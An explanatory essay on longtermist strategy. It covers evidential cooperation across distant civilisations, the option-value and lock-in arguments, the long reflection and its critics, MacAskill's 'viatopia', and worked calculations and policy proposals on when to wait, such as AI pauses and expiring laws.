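No human could calculate the compromise utility function for the whole universe, so in CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, Gloor proposes simple rules that approximate it. One is to help other cooperators' values when a small sacrifice would benefit them a lot, and to avoid harming them for a small gain. People could also work on aims that several sets of values share, or use a special skill to help values that are usually hard to benefit. Gloor notes that the first rule is good advice even for someone who rejects ECL.

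People risk choosing rules that happen to suit them. Gloor imagines *Straightforwardists*, whose aims most cooperators share, and *Complicatedists*, whose aims are unusual. The Straightforwardists might decide to support whatever helps the most values and not worry about details. This rule would appeal to them because of their own position, so its appeal is no evidence that Complicatedists elsewhere will adopt it. The Complicatedists might in turn spend all their effort protecting rare values. To gain from ECL, both have to follow a rule they would also choose in the other's position. Gloor thinks it is fair to ask whether humans can do this accurately enough to gain anything.

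Differences in power create a similar problem. Suppose a strong civilisation has ten times the resources of a weak one. If the strong one compromises fully, it loses 30 by its own values and the weak one gains 70. If the weak one compromises fully, it still loses 3 and the strong one gains 7. Even if their choices always matched, the strong civilisation would lose 23 overall by compromising fully. If it compromised on only a tenth of its resources, both would gain 4. But then the weak civilisation's decision to compromise on all its resources would have to be evidence that the strong one compromises on a tenth, and it isn't obvious that these count as the same choice.

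However, those who receive help don't need to be able to return it. Oesterheld imagines a long line of people in which each can either give $5 to the next person or keep $2. If they reason alike and don't know their places, each should give, because the person before them probably will too. If they do know their places, the first person keeps the money because nobody can give to them. The second can predict this and does the same, as does everyone after them by the same reasoning. They could avoid this by following the policy they would have committed to before they learned their places, which decision theorists call being *updateless*.

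The same problem could affect advanced AI. An AI that discovered it was at the front of the line might see no reason to cooperate, and if it could already predict what other agents would do, it would learn nothing new about them from its own choice. Oesterheld therefore thinks it may be especially important for superintelligent AIs to reason correctly about decision theory.

Three works from 2023 extend the argument. *Asymmetric ECL* covers unequal agents, while *Are our choices analogous to AIs' choices?* and Lukas Finnveden's *ECL with AI* cover AI. Whether human and AI choices are analogous matters because a human deciding what sort of AI to build is in a very different position from an AI deciding how to use a galaxy. CLR says ECL is not currently one of its research priorities.

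Nguyen, Aldred and Wasil argue in *Cooperating with aliens and (distant) AGIs* that people may be able to do more good through ECL than by working only for their own values. The main proposal for AI is to build systems that are cooperative towards other values, whether or not those systems end up with the goals their makers intended. This might benefit many distant agents even if nobody on Earth knows exactly what they want. But Treutlein warns that promoting ECL could backfire by worsening other risks from advanced AI.

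### What would change in a plan to spread only human values

A planner who accepts ECL would consider values other than reflected human values worth serving in the reachable universe. She would still give reflected human values most of the resources if she thought that the agents most like her mostly shared them. But she would look for ways to benefit other values greatly with little loss to human values, for example by including some art or knowledge that humans value only slightly. She would also avoid creating things that many kinds of agents would probably hate.

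She would have less reason to campaign for her own moral views, because if she does, she should expect similar agents elsewhere to campaign for different ones. These efforts may cancel out, as those of rival campaigns on Earth can.

ECL doesn't guarantee that the other values will be good. Oesterheld describes a version of Hofstadter's game for 20 sadists, whose prizes are hours in which to torture someone. By their own standards they should cooperate too, because that produces more torture in total. A planner who followed the weighted sum strictly would have to count sadistic values if enough cooperators held them. Other agents' horror at the torture would usually outweigh the sadists' pleasure, but this depends on the numbers and the weights. She could refuse ever to serve such values, but she would then have to expect some similar agents to exclude values that she holds.

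She also has to decide how much to risk on the argument. It depends on a disputed decision theory, an unmeasured ratio of correlations and guesses about aliens, and a mistake about any of these could remove the gain. The argument is too uncertain to justify giving up half of the reachable galaxies, but it does justify small concessions, especially those that also make cooperation easier on Earth, which would be worth making even if no distant civilisation did the same.

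## Deciding whether to commit now or keep options open

A planner who is unsure which values are good, or how much to concede to other people's, can postpone the decision. This preserves *option value*, the extra value of keeping a choice open when you expect to learn more before making it. Two different arguments appeal to option value. The extinction argument is that we should prevent human extinction because our descendants could still end civilisation later if they found that it did more harm than good. The lock-in argument is that we should avoid making any values or institutions permanent while we are unsure about them. Critics have strong objections to the extinction argument, but most of these don't apply to the lock-in argument.

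### Whether humanity could stop later

Someone who can't tell whether humanity's future will be good seems to lose little by letting it continue, because survival, unlike extinction, isn't permanent. Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider how this argument applies to settling space. Later generations will probably be better at predicting what settlement would be like, and may have thought for longer about what matters. If they conclude that it would be bad, they can choose not to settle.

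Keeping options open is valuable only if future people would decide better than we would and then act on their decision. They would need good values and accurate forecasts. They would also have to put morality before strong economic incentives, and coordinate so well that no group went ahead anyway. Failing at any one of these could lose the benefit, so moderate progress on all of them might achieve nothing.

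People who met all these conditions would probably settle space fairly decently if they did go. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect most of the harm to come from futures run by indifferent or malicious agents, who wouldn't call off settlement. For example, suppose the future has a 40 per cent chance of being good, worth +1, a 40 per cent chance of being mildly bad, worth −0.1, and a 20 per cent chance of being terrible, worth −2. Its expected value is 0.4 − 0.04 − 0.4 = −0.04. This would rise to +0.4 if people called off every bad future, but only to 0 if they called off just the mildly bad ones.

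Brauner and Grosse-Holz also modelled the option and found that it was worth 0.07 when they were 90 per cent confident that the value of the future lay between −0.9 and +0.9. If we assume a bell curve centred on 0, descendants who always avoided a bad future would add about 0.22, so the modelled option is worth about a third as much as a perfect one. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call its value fairly moderate and very uncertain.

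*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a 2023 forum post, quotes a similar objection from Lukas Gloor at length. He was answering people who thought preventing extinction should be a top priority even for someone who sees only a 1 to 20 per cent chance that creating good things matters as much as preventing bad ones. They reasoned that if suffering turned out to matter most, our descendants could act on that. Gloor replies that leaving the choice to descendants protects against suffering only if careful altruists are in charge, which is when protection is least needed. He worries more about futures that pass a point of no return by accident, before compassionate people gain control.

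Gloor still thinks option value makes preventing extinction considerably more important. Some risk of terrible outcomes will remain even after long reflection, and somebody has to be there to reduce it. Our descendants might also discover that failing to act is more dangerous than acting. And if many of them come to care about creating good things, the future will probably contain more of those things than we would expect today.

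The post also quotes DiGiovanni, who points out that settlers scattered across astronomical distances might be unable to coordinate to stop anything. One commenter added that even thoughtful people could choose terrible futures, for instance by accepting enormous suffering for the sake of enormous happiness. He compared relying on their reflection to being reassured that paperclip maximisers will reflect at length on whether to make green or blue paperclips. Option value is most reliable when the person who wants the option will also use it, but here humanity as a whole would use it.

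None of this is a reason to want extinction, and whether survival is good on average is a separate question. The post recommends putting some effort into preventing the worst futures in advance.

Wei Dai objected to the post's title. He feared that readers would remember it as claiming that keeping options open doesn't work in general, and that "the option value argument" would come to mean only the argument about extinction. He was right to separate that argument from the one for avoiding lock-in. The extinction argument relies on people in a terrible future to end it, whereas the lock-in argument is a case for acting earlier, while people can still prevent such a future. Gloor's worry about points of no return therefore supports the lock-in argument. But avoiding lock-in isn't always good, because a bad lock-in might prevent something even worse, as the post's author conceded in the comments.

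### Which choices could become permanent

Sceptics doubt that anyone alive today could make anything permanent, because values and institutions have always changed. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill answers that this change could still end, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. Rulers have lost control of the future because they die, can't choose what the next generation will value, and can't build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes. New technology could remove all of these limits.

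MacAskill's main example uses artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. Suppose a dominant country wants to make its constitution permanent. It trains an AGI to enforce the constitution and gives it control of the police and the army, which by then consist largely of robots. It stores copies of the AGI in many places so that no accident can destroy them all. As the AGI learns and changes, the country can reload the original to check that the current version still has the same goals. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US constitution. Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could inspect the other's AIs.

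Death would no longer remove tyrants if people could stop ageing or copy their minds into computers. Stalin could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Rulers could also design new citizens to agree with them, and would then need no surveillance because nobody would want to rebel. Even without a dictator, people might design all new minds to share the moral views of the day, and so lose the progress that comes from each generation questioning the last. People could also edit their own minds, and a zealot might make his faith immune to all evidence.

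If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles one first may keep it for ever. A "finders keepers" rule would favour whichever groups were most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favour the richest. Settlement could begin soon after AI starts to speed up technological progress. MacAskill says that sending small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, would probably take only minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output.

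The world could pass the point of no return long before anyone has the technology to rule for ever. MacAskill imagines leaders who can hold power for ten years, use that time to secure another 20, and use those to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". With a 90 per cent chance of success at each stage, they would have about a 35 per cent chance of completing ten stages, or 10,230 years in total.

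MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" to "lock-in" because powerful people might be able to change a system but never want to. He expects uncertainty about how good the future will be, measured by its variance, to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. This figure is his own judgement and depends on AGI arriving fairly soon. His historical examples, such as the crusade that killed about 200,000 Cathars in southern France, show that rulers often try to entrench their beliefs, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone could do so for millions of years. Still, precautions against permanent control can be justified even if such control is unlikely.

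### The long reflection and its critics

The best-known precaution is the long reflection. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord makes it the second of three stages. Humanity first reduces the risk of catastrophe to a low level and keeps it there, then reflects, and only afterwards sets out to achieve its potential. Ord thinks people should be confident about the broad shape of what they want before each step that could lock in a large part of the future, such as redesigning human biology, but he doesn't think they must settle every question first.

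Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, objects that irreversible change is normal. Many small choices, made by people who influence one another, add up within a few decades to changes that would be extremely hard to undo. Preventing this for centuries would require far more control than preventing nuclear war does, and he thinks an institution with that much control would deserve the name "world government". He also expects people to get used to a static society and see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever.

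Felix Stocker raises similar doubts in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*. He expects that only authoritarian institutions could stop people from pursuing their short-term interests for so long, and he asks why a civilisation that had spent 10,000 years on philosophy would want to stop. Others fear that restricting practical progress would make people worse at reasoning, including about morality.

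These objections are strong against freezing society but weaker against delaying a few specific actions. Languages, religions and family customs could keep changing while nobody launched ships to other stars. Ord himself hopes to keep binding international rules to a minimum, and worries that a single world state could lock in bad values. Choosing what to forbid is difficult. An interstellar launch is easy to identify, but people might change human nature just as permanently through millions of private decisions about their children's genes or their AI companions, none of which would look irreversible on its own.

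### Aiming for a good intermediate society

MacAskill, who promoted the long reflection with Ord, now treats it as one version of a broader idea, viatopia. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines a viatopia as an intermediate society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. A teenager may not know what she wants to do with her life but still know that a good education will keep her options open. In the same way, MacAskill thinks we can recognise a society well placed to find a good future without knowing what that future looks like.

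MacAskill contrasts this with two other ways of planning. Utopians choose an ideal society and aim for it, but past utopias often look appalling to later generations. Karl Popper's "piecemeal engineering" means solving the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill sees much to admire in this approach but thinks it gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive at once. For example, people can't use it to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to become wiser and more secure first.

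MacAskill's provisional list of what a viatopia needs begins with things that are useful whatever a society is aiming for: wealth, scientific knowledge, technology, the ability to avoid war and to gain from trade, and very low risks of catastrophe. He then adds conditions that should help a society to choose well:

- a wide range of futures remains possible;
- people are able to reflect on their values and want to do so;
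- better arguments tend to win public debates over time;
- collective decisions give people as much as possible of what they value;
- nobody can easily overturn these arrangements.

Advantages such as wealth and good organisation would be just as useful to fanatics, who could use them to build a hell faster. Whether a viatopia leads to good futures therefore depends mainly on the conditions in the list. These conditions can conflict, because a society that nobody can easily overturn has already made part of its future hard to change.

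In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), a forum version of the essay, MacAskill defines viatopia more precisely as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. A society with a 51 per cent chance of a best feasible future and a 49 per cent chance of extinction would therefore count. The standard is still far above his own estimate of 5 to 10 per cent for a surviving humanity. For people who don't measure value in numbers, he suggests requiring a very high chance of a near-best future and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one, which would exclude the society in this example.

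Dai replied that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, so nobody knows how to arrange debates in which the better ones win. He thinks arranging such debates probably requires a breakthrough in metaphilosophy so convincing that everyone accepts it, and that competition for status could still interfere.

Another commenter, David Mathers, asked why we should be any better at describing a viatopia than a utopia. The example of the teenager's education partly answers him, since people with opposite ambitions can agree that education helps. But she can learn from people who have grown up before her, whereas no society has yet gone through this transition. Mathers also pointed out that the list doesn't mention the concentration of power, although MacAskill had written about it at length the year before.

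A third commenter proposed well-regulated markets as a viatopia, because they let the future emerge without anyone planning it. Ord answered that a market can be efficient, in the economist's sense that nobody can gain without someone else losing, even if one person has everything and eight billion are miserable. The commenter agreed that redistribution would be essential. But the beings who most need protection, such as animals and digital workers, may own nothing to trade, and redistribution helps them only if somebody has already decided that their interests matter.

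MacAskill promised later essays on what a viatopia would look like in practice. Forethought's page listing his articles up to June 2026, *William MacAskill*, includes related work on world government and international AI projects, but none is titled as a sequel.

### When waiting is worth the risk

A planner can compare committing now with waiting by estimating how much she would learn by waiting and how likely she is to lose control in the meantime. Suppose the right values would produce a future worth 1 and the wrong values one worth 0.1. If she commits now, she has a 30 per cent chance of choosing the right values, so the expected value is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37. If she waits and keeps control, her chance rises to 70 per cent, and the expected value rises to 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.73.

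If losing control would leave a future worth 0, waiting is better unless it carries more than a 49 per cent risk of losing control, because 0.51 × 0.73 ≈ 0.37. The limit drops to 21 per cent if the resulting future would be worth −1, and to 3 per cent if it would be worth −10. The table shows the limits under other assumptions.

| Assumptions | Commit now | Wait and keep control | Highest acceptable risk if loss is worth 0 | If loss is worth −1 |
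|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.37 | 0.73 | 49% | 21% |
| Waiting raises the chance only to 40% | 0.37 | 0.46 | 20% | 6% |
| Wrong values yield 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 4% | 2% |
| Wrong values yield −1 | −0.40 | 0.40 | no limit | 57% |

Someone with an easygoing moral view, on which many futures are nearly as good as the best, has little reason to wait before committing. The case for waiting is strongest for someone who thinks the wrong values would be terrible and reflection would help a lot. People who agree about the risks may therefore still disagree about waiting, because they differ on how bad a mistake would be.

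The length of the wait matters too. If the planner has a 1 per cent chance of losing control each year, the total risk passes 49 per cent after about 68 years. To keep the total below that level over 10,000 years of reflection, the annual risk would have to stay below about 1 in 15,000. Ord therefore has good reason to put security before reflection.

She also doesn't have to decide in advance how long to wait. With a 1 per cent annual risk of ending up with nothing, the first year of waiting is worthwhile if it raises her chance of choosing correctly by more than about 0.4 percentage points. Once her chance has reached 70 per cent, she has more to lose, so another year has to add about 0.8 points. If she learns most of what she can early on, she should stop waiting well before she is certain.

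Waiting creates extra risk, but that risk has limits. Committing now has risks of its own, because other people may resist a plan they had no part in choosing.

### What waiting costs

The expansion of the universe carries some galaxies out of reach while people wait, but this loss is small compared with the risk of using all the others badly. Bostrom has argued that spending millennia to reduce existential risk by a couple of percentage points would be worthwhile. Delay can matter far more to people alive today, because many will die if it postpones AI that would have cured their diseases. But people can postpone a decision about distant galaxies without postponing medicine, and a good plan would treat the two separately.

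Rivals may act while a planner waits. If ten groups could each act alone, and each has a 5 per cent chance of doing so in any decade, the chance that at least one acts is about 40 per cent in the first decade and 64 per cent over two. MacAskill says that refusing to lock in your values can look reckless, since a liberal may fear that fascists will take over later, and a fascist may fear liberals or communists. Each then has a reason to act first, even if they would all prefer that nobody did. But a rival's victory isn't always a total loss. If a future shaped by the rival's values would be worth 0.1 to the planner instead of 0, the acceptable risk in the original example rises from 49 to 57 per cent.

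People's values may also get worse while they wait, through fashion, manipulation or the other failures of reflection. If their chance of choosing correctly fell from 30 to 20 per cent, waiting would yield only 0.28, less than committing at once, even with no risk of losing control. The planner's successors would probably be deciding by then, and she can't assume they will use the option as she would.

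Waiting can also rule out some good agreements. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some deals benefit both sides only while neither knows the outcome, as with insurance against lightning. Suppose two countries each have an even chance of getting all of 100 galaxies, and each values galaxies by the square root of their number. The gamble is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5 to each country, while splitting the galaxies evenly is worth √50 ≈ 7.1. Once one country has won, its galaxies are worth √100 = 10 to it, and it has no selfish reason to share them.

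This is a good argument for some early commitments, but a deal that only divides resources is much safer than one that settles what people must do with them. Early deals are also hard to enforce. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* explains that common law typically doesn't enforce contracts over future income, so people might have to rely on private arrangements or AI instead.

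The hardest problem to avoid in keeping options open is that someone needs the power to make everyone else wait. An institution that can stop every country and company from making irreversible choices may be able to make one itself. The planner then has to consider both the risk that this institution becomes tyrannical and the risk that rivals break the rules, and reducing either can increase the other.

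### Ways of keeping options open

Some ways of keeping options open require much less power than others. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill suggests that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began under interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Its members started negotiating permanent agreements after five years, and these came into force four years later.

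Expiry dates suit laws on questions that nobody yet knows how to answer, such as what rights AIs should have. They suit basic protections less well, because a ban on torturing digital minds would be most likely to lapse when powerful people wanted to torture them. Twenty years may be too long if AIs do centuries' worth of thinking in that time, so MacAskill suggests that laws could instead expire after a set amount of computation. An expiry date also can't undo what people did while the law was in force. For example, a country that launches probes to other galaxies under a temporary permit can't call them back when the permit runs out.

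For this reason, countries need to set limits on irreversible actions before anyone takes them. MacAskill proposes delaying large-scale mining and settlement in space. The sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country or company that captured much of it could outgrow all the others without fighting them. Countries could agree now on rules that would take effect later, for example once the space economy reached 1 per cent of the Earth's. New treaties could also require international agreement for any journey beyond the solar system, unless inspectors confirmed that its purpose was scientific. MacAskill thinks such a clause might meet little resistance today because governments consider rapid expansion into space unlikely.

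This is the most attractive of the proposals, because it delays something that hardly anyone needs soon. But it has to bind everyone who can build a suitable spacecraft. A podcast episode in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter discusses why SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity. That would make a limit easier to enforce, since one government would have authority over most launches. It would also let that government shut its rivals out of space and exempt itself from the limit.

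An AI pause could delay many irreversible decisions at once, but it is harder to agree on. If either the United States or China slowed down, the other could speed up. Both governments might still prefer a slower pace, since an economy that doubled every six months could threaten their hold on power. MacAskill suggests that the United States could promise China a share of the benefits in return for a lead, because a guaranteed 80 per cent of an enormous gain is better than an 80 per cent chance of all of it. China would need strong reasons to believe the promise, since it would have little power to enforce it afterwards.

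In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) proposes starting with a one-month pause, which the leading country might manage alone without losing its lead. The country's leaders could then decide they needed another month, and later several more. They could also invite representatives of every country to write a constitution for the world after AGI, and to adopt a temporary one if time ran out. *Idea* (2026) develops his proposal for a meeting further, and would let a country send delegates only if it verifiably paused AI development.

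A short pause is easier to agree on than a long one, and its length can depend on what people learn. But supporters of fast AI development may refuse even a month if they know that others hope to extend it, and hiding that hope would be dishonest. One commenter on MacAskill's proposal pointed out that a constitution for a month, then one for a year, then one for longer could gradually lead to lock-in. A rule that each extension needs fresh consent, with development resuming if the vote fails, would guard against this and against the small group with a permanent veto that Hanson describes. But it would also make it easy for a few impatient governments to end the pause too soon. A month-long pause at the last moment would not satisfy Dai, who wants an early pause.

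Dispersing power protects the other measures from abuse by whoever runs them. MacAskill suggests buying military AI from several providers, training AI to refuse to help with coups, and having several branches of government oversee its use. He also wants a coalition to build the most advanced AI, partly because even a democracy could become autocratic once its rulers no longer need human workers or soldiers. But sharing control can let more groups act alone, as in the example with ten rivals. The best arrangement would prevent any group from taking an irreversible step alone, while giving many groups the power to block one. Limits on space settlement could work this way if several countries had to approve each launch. This arrangement is much harder to apply to AI research, because a single company can improve its software without anyone outside noticing.
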